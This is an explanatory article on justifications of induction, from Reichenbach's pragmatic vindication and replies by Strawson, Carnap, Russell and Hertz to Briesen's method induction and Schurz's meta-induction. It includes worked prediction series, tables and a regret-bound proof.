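Salmon gave examples of circular arguments that prove little. If snow is white, then modus ponens is valid; snow is white; therefore modus ponens is valid. The conclusion is not among the premises, but the argument uses the rule it is meant to support. We could defend the fallacy from the start of this section in the same way. If the fallacy is valid, then coal is black; coal is black; therefore the fallacy is valid.

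Max Black, an American philosopher, used induction to defend induction. He argued that a rule that predicts more of what we have usually seen has usually been successful, so it will probably succeed next time. Salmon answered with a rule that predicts the opposite of what we have usually seen. This rule has usually failed, so by its own standards it will probably succeed next time. Both arguments rely on the same track record, and each convinces only people who already accept the rule it defends. Reichenbach avoided this circularity by defending induction without using it.

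The truth-table argument for modus ponens is circular too, but it is more informative than the argument about snow. People who test rules this way will accept some and reject others, including the fallacy. Huber similarly says that classical logic does not justify every other system of logic relative to the aim of preserving truth by necessity. He proposes escaping the circle by justifying deduction by induction and induction by deduction, each relative to a different end.

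Huber starts with the inferences that we know follow the rules of classical logic and whose premises and conclusions we know to be true or false. Every one of these has had either a false premise or a true conclusion. By induction, we conclude that all inferences that follow the rules do too. Huber therefore thinks Haack is mistaken to object that the result would be too weak, because the conclusion is that deduction always preserves truth in the actual world. It does not show that deduction must preserve truth in every possible world, but that is a different aim.

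To justify induction, Huber uses a simpler rule than Reichenbach's. The rule is to accept "all F are G" until somebody finds an F that is not G. Someone following it accepts that all loaves nourish until a loaf poisons somebody. They will never have to give up a true generalisation, and they will give up a false one for good once a counterexample turns up. Huber assumes that every relevant fact eventually comes to light and that nobody forgets it. Under this assumption, we can prove by deduction that the rule will settle on all and only the true generalisations.

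Huber argues that this is not circular because the two ends are different. He compares it to two friends vouching for each other. If each vouched only that whatever the other said was true, we would learn nothing. But they could vouch for different qualities. Ingrid could vouch that the rules Desmond recommends work here, while Desmond vouches that Ingrid will eventually settle on the truth wherever she is.

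Huber does not claim to have justified induction and deduction together, so his argument gives someone who doubts both no starting point. The justification of deduction is also no stronger than the induction it relies on, and we have proved only that this induction will eventually settle on the truth, not that it has already done so. His argument works best as a reply to people who think that deduction is secure and only induction needs a justification.

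### Strawson and Carnap on starting from accepted standards

Some philosophers, including P. F. Strawson in *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), thought that Reichenbach was trying to answer a question that makes no sense. Strawson argued that we justify an inference by showing that it meets accepted standards. We can do this for a particular inductive inference, but there are no standards left to apply to induction as a whole. Salmon quotes him as writing that "to call a particular belief reasonable or unreasonable is to apply inductive standards". He held that being reasonable means matching the strength of our beliefs to the strength of the evidence, so asking whether it is reasonable to do this is like asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable.

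Salmon replied that "reasonable" has two meanings, which correspond to validation and vindication. A belief can be reasonable because we reached it by accepted methods, and a method can be reasonable because it is the best way to achieve our ends. Relying on induction is obviously reasonable in the sense of following accepted methods. Salmon wrote that, on Strawson's view, the reward for using induction is that "you can call yourself 'reasonable'". Whether induction also helps us reach true conclusions is a real question, and Hume's arguments give us reason to doubt that it does. The everyday meaning of "reasonable" cannot settle this, because the people who established that meaning had mostly never heard of Hume.

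He added that Strawson's view would make our most basic standards a matter of convention. Another community might have different standards and reject conclusions that we consider well established. If its members trusted crystal balls, for instance, they could call anyone who consulted one "reasonable". We could point out that they do not follow our rules, but we could not say that ours are better for finding out facts. Strawson can answer someone who merely asks whether inductive beliefs have evidence in their favour, but not someone who asks what they gain by following the evidence.

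Rudolf Carnap also started from judgments that people already make. His inductive logic consisted of axioms for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he argued that we have to accept them because of our intuitive judgments about which inductive inferences are valid. One such judgment is that our degrees of confidence should correspond to a fair system of bets, roughly one that does not commit anybody to a certain loss. In 1968 he called the ability to make these judgments "inductive intuition" and argued that deductive logic rests on a similar intuition. He admitted that this seems circular, but thought that we cannot avoid some circularity when we try to clarify our own ideas. Nobody could teach inductive logic to someone who was "inductively blind", unable to tell good inductive steps from bad ones even in the simplest cases.

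Carnap was right that argument has to start somewhere, since a person who could not follow a single deductive step could not learn logic either. Huber objects that this does not make our intuitions correct. Many people refuse to infer "Athens is the capital of Greece or the moon is made of cheese" from "Athens is the capital of Greece", although the inference is valid. Huber used this example against a related view held by Nelson Goodman, but it also casts doubt on intuition as a source of logic. He also argues that Carnap's account requires knowledge about the world that does not come from experience, although Carnap's works of the 1930s and 1940s had denied that there is any. A vindication needs no such knowledge, because we can prove that a rule serves an end. But it leaves people free to reject the end, and Carnap could not have accepted this, because he thought that questions of rationality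 do not depend on experience at all.

### Russell's postulates and the 1949 letter

Russell agreed with Reichenbach that science needs induction and that Hume's arguments are sound, but he did not think a practical justification was enough. Pincock's *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* traces their exchange through the 1940s. In a 1944 book about Russell's philosophy, to which both contributed, Reichenbach described knowledge as a tool for predicting the future. Russell answered that this changes nothing, because a tool whose predictions fail is "no better than astrology". He saw no way forward except to assert dogmatically that we know the principle of induction or something like it.

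Soon afterwards, Russell decided that the principle of induction is false if we apply it without restrictions. Suppose someone has eaten 100 loaves and all of them were nourishing. The loaves all belong to the class of nourishing things, but also to the class of nourishing things other than the next loaf. The next loaf cannot belong to this second class, so inferring that it does is certain to be wrong. Because we can invent such classes for any set of observations, Russell concluded that induction is legitimate only for some properties and relations.

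In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell replaced the principle of induction with five postulates about the world. One is that any event very often has another much like it nearby, a moment earlier or later. He wrote that either we know something independently of experience "or science is moonshine". He chose postulates that would make sense of the inferences people already make, and did not claim to prove them.

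Pincock explains that Russell no longer thought we could tell from the inside whether we have this knowledge. Animals have adapted to their environment, so they tend to expect what usually happens, and the postulates are a refined version of these expectations. Two people might reason in exactly the same way, but only the one who lives in a world that fits the postulates would have knowledge. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, reads Russell differently, as still believing that we can know such principles by reason alone. Shaffer adds that this looks ad hoc unless there is independent evidence that we have such knowledge.

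In a 1949 letter to Russell about *Human Knowledge*, Reichenbach argued that Russell had no need to abandon empiricism and had misunderstood him on the decisive point. "There are other reasons to make assertions than reasons based on belief", he wrote. In his view, we make blind posits as a means to an end and do not have to believe they are true. He called the idea of rational belief "the root of all evil in the theory of knowledge".

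He also rejected Russell's claim to have shown that the inductive posit is false, because a posit is a decision, and decisions are neither true nor false. He did not think invented classes cause any difficulty for the straight rule either. Suppose we define a class that contains the first 100 loaves and no later ones. After 100 loaves, the observed frequency of members is 1, so the rule leads us to posit a limit of 1. The frequency then falls to 0.1 after 1,000 loaves and 0.01 after 10,000, and our posits fall with it towards the correct limit of 0. In a brief reply, Russell conceded a mathematical error in another of his objections, but thought most of the other points were still open to argument.

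Reichenbach's reply is correct about the limit, but Pincock argues that it does not address the difficulty. Chemists expect carbon to melt if it gets hot enough, because nearly every other substance does. Pincock imagines someone who says that a substance "smelts" if it melts below 2,000 degrees or never melts at all. If nobody has yet heated anything above 2,000 degrees, every observation is consistent with the claim that all substances smelt, so this person predicts that carbon will never melt. Each prediction extends a pattern with no observed exceptions, but the two contradict each other. Heating carbon further would help settle the matter, but until then, the straight rule gives no reason to choose one description over the other. Russell's restrictions were an attempt to provide one.

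Whether he succeeded depends on why we should accept his postulates. Feigl pointed out in 1934 that knowledge may be impossible without order in nature, but that "it does not follow from the fact that we demand something that we get" it. Salmon's objection to Strawson also applies, since another community could adopt different postulates and neither could show that its own were the ones that fit the world. Science would then rest on faith. Reichenbach avoided this by not asking anyone to believe that the world is orderly, but he had to give up the claim that our predictions are likely to come true.

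In 1957, Salmon thought nobody had adequately justified induction. He argued only that the critics had given no good reason to stop trying. To refute Reichenbach's approach, he wrote, they would have to describe a possible world in which induction fails and some other method works.

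## Can another method succeed where induction fails?

Salmon asked critics for a possible world in which induction fails and some other method works. Paul Hertz, a German physicist and logician, had already argued in a 1936 *Erkenntnis* article that such worlds are possible. Reichenbach answered him in the same volume and again in his 1938 book.

### Success without a limit

Hertz objected that Reichenbach's definition of a predictable world was too strict, because people might be able to foresee events even in a world where no series has a limit. In such a world, a scientist who relied only on induction would miss predictions that others could make.

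Premise 3 of the numbered argument is only about finding limits. To answer Hertz, Reichenbach needed the stronger claim that no method successfully predicts a series that has no limit. The two claims are easy to confuse. According to Gerhard Schurz (2021), Reichenbach argued for three versions of his justification without sufficiently distinguishing them.

The series of doubling blocks, which starts with one A, two events that are not A and four A's, shows that the stronger claim is false. The series has no limit, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every event. One way is to write the event's number in binary and predict an A if the binary number has an odd number of digits. Event 5 is 101 in binary, so it is an A, and event 12 is 1100, so it is not.

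Someone who only counts A's does much worse. Suppose they predict whichever kind of event has been more frequent so far, or A if there is a tie. At the end of each block, the kind that has just occurred is ahead by about a third of all the events so far. Their predictions are then all wrong for about the first third of the next block, until the other kind catches up.

| Events | Kind | Frequency of A at end of block | Wrong predictions in block | Lowest hit rate during block | Hit rate at end of block |
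|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 | not A | 0.333 | 12 of 32 | 0.442 | 0.619 |
| 64–127 | A | 0.669 | 21 of 64 | 0.464 | 0.646 |
| 128–255 | not A | 0.333 | 44 of 128 | 0.480 | 0.651 |
| 256–511 | A | 0.667 | 85 of 256 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| 512–1,023 | not A | 0.333 | 172 of 512 | 0.493 | 0.662 |

The hit rate in the table is the share of all predictions since the start of the series that were right. It has no limit either, but swings between about 1/2 and 2/3.

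The opposite can also happen. In the series not-A, A, not-A, A, ..., the frequency of A has the limit 1/2, and the straight rule finds it quickly. After 99 events the posit is 49/99, which is only 0.005 too low. But a person who predicts whichever kind has been more frequent, and A in a tie, is wrong every time. Before each odd-numbered event the two kinds are tied, so they predict A and get not-A. Before each even-numbered event not-A is ahead by one, so they predict not-A and get A. After a million events their posit is exactly 1/2, but none of their predictions has been correct. Tossing a coin would have given them about half a million correct predictions. Finding limits and predicting single events are therefore different aims, and success at one does not guarantee any success at the other.

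We can build a series like this against any method that gives a definite prediction for each event from earlier ones, by making every event the opposite of what the method predicts. Someone who follows the method is then always wrong, while someone who predicts the opposite is always right. The alternating series results from doing this to the rule of predicting the more frequent kind. No method of this sort can therefore do as well as every other method in every possible series. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, draws the same conclusion from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of what methods can discover from ever more data.

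### Reichenbach's answer to Hertz

Reichenbach replied that people can sometimes describe a series without a limit by using series that have one. He called a series reducible if this is possible, and gave the example of a series whose frequency oscillates between two values.

The block series is reducible in this sense, because we can sort its events by whether the previous event was an A. Among the first 1,023 events, 341 follow an A, and 336 of these are A's, a frequency of 0.985. Another 681 follow an event that is not A, and only four of these are A's, a frequency of 0.006. The exceptions occur only when a new block starts, which happens more and more rarely, so the two frequencies have the limits 1 and 0.

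Someone who applies the straight rule to these two groups will soon predict that each event will be like the last. From the second event to the 1,023rd, this method is wrong nine times, while predicting the more frequent kind is wrong 346 times. Reichenbach was therefore right that induction can succeed in a series without a limit. But, as in the every-third series, somebody has to think of sorting the events this way. We also need to be able to tell which group an event belongs to before it happens. Any series with endlessly many A's contains a group with a limit of 1, namely the A's themselves, but this doesn't help anyone who does not yet know which events they are.

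Reichenbach expected a critic to imagine a world in which no series has a limit but a clairvoyant foretells every event. He argued that such a world is impossible because the clairvoyant's hits and misses also form a series. If every prediction is right, the frequency of hits is always 1, so its limit is 1. He thought a less gifted clairvoyant would have a lower limit. In both cases the world contains a series with a limit, which someone using the straight rule would find. He concluded that "if prediction is possible, there are series with limits of the frequencies".

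He added that we would need this series anyway to tell a clairvoyant from an impostor. We would compare the forecasts with what happened and, if they matched well, infer by induction that they would continue to match. Since we have a convergence proof for the straight rule but not for the clairvoyant, he thought we should use the straight rule to check the clairvoyant. If the clairvoyant passed the test, Reichenbach was willing to prefer their forecasts to those of the straight rule. He wrote that induction "may lead to its own supersession" and saw no contradiction in this.

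The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends premise 3 with this reply, arguing that if another method succeeded, the limit would exist and induction would succeed too. But the other method's success would only require its hit rate to have a limit, not the frequency of the events. Someone who predicts the block series perfectly has a hit rate whose limit is 1, while the frequency of A still has no limit.

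### Checking a clairvoyant and predicting like one

Philosophers now distinguish two levels at which people use induction. At the object level, people use it to predict events in the world, such as whether the next loaf will nourish them. At the method level, they apply it to the track records of prediction methods.

Suppose a clairvoyant has foretold 1,000 events in a series with no limiting frequency and no pattern anyone else has noticed, and 990 of the forecasts were right. A person who applies the straight rule at the method level posits that 99 percent of the forecasts will be right. Someone who applies it at the object level keeps changing their posit about the events and may predict them no better than by tossing a coin. Reichenbach's reply shows that induction is a good way to evaluate the clairvoyant, but not that induction about events is as good as clairvoyance, and in this world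 it is much worse.

Brian Skyrms raised this objection in the 1960s, and Schurz has since developed it. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg agrees that it does not seem possible to reconcile the two levels in a way that vindicates Reichenbach's rule.

Someone who has checked the clairvoyant's record can copy the forecasts and do equally well, but only if the clairvoyant shares them in time. A clairvoyant who wrote them down and revealed them only after the events would outdo everyone else, and induction would not help anyone catch up. Copying forecasts is also a different method from projecting the observed frequency of events, so its success would not justify that projection. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach did not work out how a person using induction should act on the clairvoyant's record. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive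 Generalizations*, adds that Reichenbach did not try to show that this person could predict as successfully as the clairvoyant.

Schurz's own solution is meta-induction, which combines the forecasts of all available methods according to their past success. Briesen proposes a repair that uses only the straight rule.

### Briesen's two-step repair

Briesen first proves that the straight rule is the best way to look for reliable methods. He then uses it to compare the methods people actually have. He calls a method reliable if the proportion of its predictions that are correct has a limit above some threshold, such as 0.8. He uses the term "method induction" for applying the straight rule to a method's hits and misses.

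The proof follows the pattern of Reichenbach's. If a reliable method for predicting events exists, the frequency of its hits has a limit above 0.8, and method induction finds that limit. If no reliable method exists, nobody can find one. Method induction is therefore at least as good as any other way of looking for reliable methods, provided people continue for long enough.

Suppose a forecaster gets the first 50 predictions wrong and then nine in every ten right. The limit of their hit rate is 0.9, so they are reliable, but the observed rate does not reach 0.8 until about the 450th prediction. People who use method induction will consider the forecaster unreliable until then, and will change their minds for good soon afterwards.

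Hertz's objection does not affect this proof as it affected Reichenbach's. Although a clairvoyant can predict events whose frequency has no limit, nobody can find a reliable method where none exists. If there is a perfect clairvoyant, consulting them is a reliable method, and method induction will find it if their forecasts are on record.

The proof depends on the definition of reliability. Reichenbach wrongly wrote that any method of prediction defines a series with a limit. In the block series, the hit rate of someone who predicts the more frequent kind swings between about 1/2 and 2/3 forever. That method is too poor to matter, but Briesen imagines a much better one, whose hit rate swings between 0.81 and 0.99. It is still not reliable under the definition, because its hit rate has no limit. Hertz's objection therefore applies to methods too, since a method can succeed without its hit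 rate having a limit.

Briesen suggests two ways to deal with this case. One is to accept that the method is not reliable, but then his argument would not show how to find it, even though it would be very useful for prediction. The other, which seems better, is to relax the definition so that the hit rate only has to stay within a fixed margin, such as 0.09, of some value. Briesen only needs the hit rate to eventually stay above the threshold, and anyone who keeps a record will see that it does.

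The second part of the repair is the observation that scientists' predictions have come true much more often than those of clairvoyants and miracle healers. Method induction therefore favours scientific methods, including induction about events. Briesen acknowledges that this is an empirical claim and that method induction could come to favour other methods. He thinks scientists are always justified in using method induction, but not in sticking to induction about events regardless of its record. This also meets Hertz's worry that scientists would ignore other ways of foreseeing the future.

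Briesen argues that people can evaluate methods for inferring general laws in the same way, by checking which method has produced the fewest false ones. False laws are harder to count than false predictions. We can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather within a day, but a law covers all future cases, so we can only know that nobody has refuted it yet. A method that has produced ten false laws will appear to have made no errors until someone finds a counterexample to one of them.

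### Is the appeal to track records circular?

Briesen says that his argument is not circular, because it justifies induction about events by using method induction rather than induction about events itself. He has justified method induction by a proof that relies on no observations. The proof also stops the regress, since method induction does not need support from induction at a higher level.

A critic could answer that both kinds of induction use the straight rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an argument rule-circular if it uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. Black's defence of induction was of this kind, and Salmon could defend the opposite rule in the same way. But there is no proof like Briesen's for the opposite rule. Someone who expected methods to do the opposite of what they have done so far would posit a future hit rate of 1 − h(n), where h(n) is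 the observed rate. For a forecaster whose hit rate has the limit 0.9, these posits would converge to 0.1. The posits converge to the true limit only if it is exactly 1/2.

The charge of circularity is therefore too strong, but Briesen applies a proof about people who keep records indefinitely to the records we have today. A thousand past hits are compatible with any limiting frequency of hits, just as a thousand past A's are compatible with any limiting frequency of A's. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, points out that inferring a method's reliability from its past success means projecting that success into the future, which is the kind of step Hume questioned. Henderson's main target is Schurz, but the point also applies to Briesen's claim that his strategy justifies the reliability of induction about events. The strategy justifies at most what Reichenbach would call a blind posit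 that this induction is reliable.

Sterkenburg has a similar reservation about Schurz's version, which he thinks can justify following scientific methods only for now. Schurz replies that the same is true of any scientific theory, because new evidence can always overturn it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the justification is temporary, but it does not help establish whether the justification is right today.

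Briesen admits that rules with a shrinking correction also cause difficulty at the method level. After n predictions, one such rule posits a clairvoyant's hit rate plus 1,000/n, up to a maximum of 1. This rule also finds every limit, but for more than 3,300 predictions it would count a clairvoyant who is right half the time as reliable. The proof supports this rule and the straight rule equally, though they could give opposite verdicts on clairvoyance today. Briesen accepts that his repair works only if there is some other reason to prefer the straight rule.

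People may also disagree about what the records are. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, questions whether philosophers can initially treat clairvoyance as an open possibility and then reject it because of the evidence. In his view, the usual reason for rejecting it is that it conflicts with the results of scientific induction. If we dismiss a report that someone foretold an earthquake because science leaves no room for such foresight, we have already used induction about events to compile the record that is supposed to support induction. Schurz answers that the reason for rejecting clairvoyance is its poor record, not a prior commitment to science. This answer works when both sides accept the same written forecasts and outcomes, but not when they disagree about whether a forecast came true.

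In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) raises two more problems. Both are about Schurz's use of track records, but Briesen uses track records in much the same way.

One problem is deciding which predictions belong on induction's record. Induction has done well with sunrises and the mass of electrons, and badly with stock prices and with physics beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. If we count only the fields where it has worked, it is bound to have a good record. The same problem arises in the two worked series, because predicting the more frequent kind and predicting more of the last event both generalise from what we have observed. In the block series the first method fails about a third of the time and the second almost never, while in the alternating series both fail every time.

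Schurz holds that his approach does not need a sharp definition of an inductive method. Briesen could similarly say that method induction rates each method separately, whatever we call that method. But his conclusion would then support particular scientific methods with good track records, rather than induction about events in general.

Bakshi's other problem is that more than one method always has the same good record. A method could agree with scientists about everything until today but disagree with them from tomorrow. Its record would be the same as theirs, so the straight rule would give the two methods the same future hit rate, although they make opposite predictions. Bakshi calls such rivals Goodman methods, after Nelson Goodman, who posed a similar puzzle about the terms we use to describe our observations. Schurz wants to exclude them because they are more complex than ordinary methods.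 Bakshi replies that expecting simpler methods to do better is already an inductive assumption about the world.

Briesen explicitly leaves Goodman's puzzle aside, but his repair cannot avoid it. If scientists go on predicting well, a rival method that starts disagreeing with them tomorrow will soon have a worse record. But other rivals will agree with them until next week or next year, and today all these methods have identical records. Briesen therefore needs a reason other than their records to recommend the scientists' predictions over the rivals'.

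## Predicting from the track records of all available methods

Someone who has rated all the available methods still has to decide what to forecast for tomorrow, and the good methods may disagree. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz designed meta-induction to combine their forecasts. Like Reichenbach, he argues that his method is optimal without claiming that it is reliable, but he applies induction to the track records of methods instead of to events, and he supports his argument with theorems from machine learning. He gave his fullest account in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) and has since extended it in reply to critics.

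### The prediction game

Schurz describes prediction as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, every method forecasts the next event, and then the event happens. Events and forecasts are both numbers from 0 to 1. For rain, 1 can mean that it rains and 0 that it stays dry, while humidity can take any value in between. A method can forecast 0.7 for rain even though it will either rain or not.

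A person can consult a pool of methods, which may include the straight rule, weather models, horoscopes and clairvoyants. The person need not understand how a method works, but must see each forecast before the event and know the method's record. This excludes a clairvoyant who reveals forecasts only afterwards. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, considers such methods irrelevant because nobody can use them.

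The loss of a forecast measures how wrong it was. The simplest measure is the distance between the forecast and the event, so a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry. A method's success rate is 1 minus its average loss so far. If a method only ever forecasts 0 or 1, its success rate is the share of its forecasts that were right.

The aim is to have a success rate about as high as that of the best method in the pool, whatever happens. Schurz assumes nothing about the events. Their frequency may have no limit, and an opponent may even choose them to make the player fail.

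### Why copying the best forecaster can fail

Suppose that rainy and dry days alternate. Ruth always forecasts rain and Dan always forecasts a dry day, so each is right half the time. But someone who copies whoever was right the day before will copy Ruth after each rainy day and Dan after each dry one, and so will be wrong every day from the second day on.

Copying whoever has the better overall record does not solve the problem. Ruth and Dan are tied before every odd-numbered day, and Ruth is one correct prediction ahead before every even-numbered day. A person who copies the leader, and copies Dan when the two are tied, is therefore wrong every day. The person who predicted the more frequent kind of event in the earlier alternating series was in effect doing the same thing, copying the better of two forecasters who each always predict one kind of event.

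Copying the leader works well if one method eventually takes the lead for good. But Schurz points out that other players can drive the copier's success rate to zero by forecasting badly whenever they lead.

Sterkenburg explains that every other way of choosing either 0 or 1 has the same problem, since the weather could always be the opposite of the forecast. Ruth or Dan would still be right at least half the time, because every day is either rainy or dry. To avoid such failures, the player must be able to give forecasts between 0 and 1.

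### Weighting methods by their lead

Schurz's first solution was to give more weight to methods that have done better than the player. Suppose that Mia follows this rule. She keeps a running total of everyone's losses, including her own. A method's lead is Mia's total loss minus the method's total loss, so a method has a positive lead if it has done better than she has. Dividing the lead by the number of rounds gives the difference between the two success rates. Mia ignores every method that is not ahead of her and averages the forecasts of the others in proportion to their leads:

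forecast = (L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + L_K f_K) / (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K)

K is the number of methods, f is a method's forecast for the next event, and L is the method's lead over Mia, or 0 if it is not ahead of her. Mia gives all methods equal weight on the first day and whenever none is ahead of her.

With Ruth and Dan as the pool and alternating weather, the first eight days go as follows.

| Day | Weather | Mia's forecast | Mia's loss | Ruth's lead afterwards | Dan's lead afterwards |
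|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Dry | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Dry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Dry | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 7 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Dry | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Before the sixth day, Ruth's lead is 1.5 and Dan's is 0.5, so Mia gives Ruth three quarters of the weight and Dan one quarter, and forecasts 0.75. After eight days her success rate is only 0.32, while Ruth and Dan both have 0.5. But her forecasts move closer to 0.5 over time, and her success rate rises to about 0.45 after 100 days and 0.495 after 10,000. The two leads keep growing, to about 5 after 100 days and 50 after 10,000, but much more slowly than the number of days.

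If one method is clearly better, Mia soon copies it. Suppose the pool consists of a clairvoyant who is always right and someone who is always wrong. Mia forecasts 0.5 on the first day. From the second day on, she gives the clairvoyant all the weight and has no further losses.

But Mia can be slow to adjust to a change. Suppose it rains for 100 days and then never again. Mia copies Ruth from the second day through the first 100 dry days, because Dan's record is still worse than Ruth's. She forecasts 0.5 on day 201 and copies Dan from then on. After 1,000 days her total loss is 101 and Dan's is 100, so her success rate is 0.899 and his is 0.9. She has almost matched the best forecaster in the pool, but she was wrong for 100 days in a row. She could have done much better if the pool had included someone who always forecasts the same weather as the day before. Schurz acknowledges that meta-induction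 cannot succeed without competent methods to draw on, and recommends using it in addition to them.

### The theorem and its proof

Mia's rule comes with a guarantee that holds for every series of events. If there are K methods in the pool, then after n rounds

(best success rate in the pool) − (Mia's success rate) ≤ √(K/n).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, so in the long run Mia does at least as well as the best method in the pool. Sterkenburg traces this bound to Schurz's 2008 paper and to a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. Machine learning researchers call a method's lead "regret" because it measures how much better the player would have done by following that method from the start.

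The theorem requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1 and the loss function to be convex, meaning that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses. Suppose two people forecast 0.2 and 0.8, and it rains. If loss is the distance between the forecast and 1, their losses are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and a forecast of 0.5 also has a loss of 0.5. If loss is the squared distance, their losses are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A measure that counted every forecast except exactly 0 or 1 as completely wrong would not be convex, because hedging between Ruth and Dan would then be worse than following either.

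The proof tracks the sum of the squares of the positive leads. In the table above, this sum is 0.25 after the first day, 0.5 after the second and about 4.2 after the eighth.

In each round, a method's lead changes by Mia's loss minus the method's loss. If we multiply each method's change by its lead before the round, counting negative leads as 0, the products never add up to more than zero. This is because Mia's forecast is the average of the methods' forecasts weighted by these leads, and since the loss is convex, her loss is at most the average of the methods' losses with the same weights. On the sixth day, for example, Ruth's lead of 1.5 fell by 0.25 and Dan's lead of 0.5 rose by 0.75, so the total is 1.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.

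If a lead L changes by c, its square becomes L² + 2Lc + c². When we add up the squares for all the methods, the middle terms total zero or less, as we have just seen. Each last term is at most 1, because losses lie between 0 and 1. The sum of squares can therefore grow by at most K in each round, and treating negative leads as 0 can only make our estimate too high. After n rounds the sum is at most nK, so no single lead can be greater than √(nK). Dividing by n gives the bound.

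Reichenbach could prove that the straight rule would find a limit if one exists, but not how soon. Schurz's bound applies after any given number of rounds. He now uses weights that give a better bound for large pools of methods. Each method's weight is e^(−η × its total loss), where η shrinks slowly as the rounds go by. For K methods after n rounds, these exponential weights guarantee a shortfall of at most 1.77 × √(ln K / n), where ln is the natural logarithm.

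| Methods | Rounds | Greatest shortfall, weighting by lead | Greatest shortfall, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.316 | 0.047 |

These figures are for the worst case, and Mia's actual shortfall with Ruth and Dan was only about a third of the bound after 100 days. But the guarantee is only relative to the best method in the pool. If the best of ten methods has a success rate of 0.55 after 1,000 rounds, weighting by lead is guaranteed a rate of only 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 guaranteed by forecasting 0.5 for rain every day.

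Many decisions do not allow hedging, since a person either takes an umbrella or does not. One option is to decide at random, for example by taking the umbrella with probability 0.7 if the weighted forecast is 0.7. The bound then holds for the expected success rate, provided the weather does not depend on the random choice. Schurz rejects this as a solution to Hume's problem because that condition is an assumption about the world. He instead imagines a group of meta-inductivists who divide up the forecasts, so that seven out of ten forecast rain. The group's average success rate satisfies the bound, apart from a rounding error of at most 0.05 for a group of ten. This avoids the assumption, but one member could still be wrong every time. Sterkenburg thinks it is simpler and more general to let a single person forecast probabilities.

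### From meta-induction back to ordinary induction

The theorem does not favour induction about events over astrology. Schurz therefore adds an empirical second step. Bakshi quotes his premise that in many fields some inductive method has been significantly more successful than every non-inductive one, while "in no field was a noninductive method significantly more successful" than all the inductive ones. Meta-induction therefore favours inductive methods today, and Schurz concludes that the proof justifying meta-induction also justifies us in favouring them. *Gerhard Schurz, Optimality Justifications*, in the BJPS Review of Books, says he makes this claim only for domains where induction has proved reliable.

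Sterkenburg points out that one can favour a method without following it. Suppose that scientific forecasts have been right 90 percent of the time over 1,000 rounds, and that 100 rival methods have each been right 89 percent of the time. With exponential weights, science has about seven times as much weight as any rival, but only 6 percent of the total. If all the rivals forecast a dry day and scientists forecast rain, the combined forecast would be close to the rivals'. Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz needs the stronger premise that science has been so much more successful than its rivals that it has almost all the weight, but he is not sure that this is true.

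The premise may be less demanding than it sounds. If the rivals in this example had been right 85 percent of the time, science would have more than 99 percent of the weight. A modest advantage is therefore enough if it has lasted for many rounds, but it must be over every method in the pool. In some fields, such as stock price prediction, inductive methods have no clear lead.

Henderson objects that even a close match between the two forecasts would not be enough. A coin toss might give the same forecast as careful scientific reasoning, but this would not justify relying on the coin. In her view, meta-induction succeeds because it uses other methods' successes, while induction about events succeeds, if it does, because the world is regular in some way. She concludes that their agreement alone does not transfer the justification of one to the other. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the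 Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz replies that the premise she attacks is too strong, but that he needs only a much weaker one.

Science differs from the coin in a way that helps Schurz. Mia's forecast agrees with the scientists' forecast because she weighted them by their track record, so the agreement is not luck. But she still uses their forecast because it is the best-supported one in the pool, and that is not a reason to think that the regularities they rely on will continue.

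Schurz and Paul Thorn have also suggested using John Norton's material theory of induction to decide which methods count as inductive. According to this theory, there is no universal inductive rule, and an inference is good if facts about its particular subject support it. Bakshi thinks the theory fits badly with meta-induction. Marie Curie inferred that all radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride, and Norton considers this a good inference because an established principle about crystals supported it. But at the time her method had no record of outperforming its rivals, so meta-induction would have given no reason to prefer it. Meta-induction can therefore support a new scientific idea only after people have tested the idea's predictions, although scientists often have good reason to take such an idea seriously earlier.

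### Infinite and growing pools

The bound depends on the number of methods in the pool, which has to be finite. Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative-Justification solve Hume's Problem?*, argued that meta-induction fails against infinitely many methods. For example, a pool could contain one forecaster for every possible series of rainy and dry days. Whatever Mia forecasts, the weather may differ from it by at least 0.5. If this happened every day, her success rate would never exceed 0.5, but there would always be someone in the pool who had been right every day.

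Schurz answers, as Bakshi reports, that people have limited minds and can only consider finitely many methods. Sterkenburg agrees that the pool of science and its actual rivals is finite, but argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool, since people keep inventing new methods. A guarantee about today's ten methods does not cover an eleventh proposed next year.

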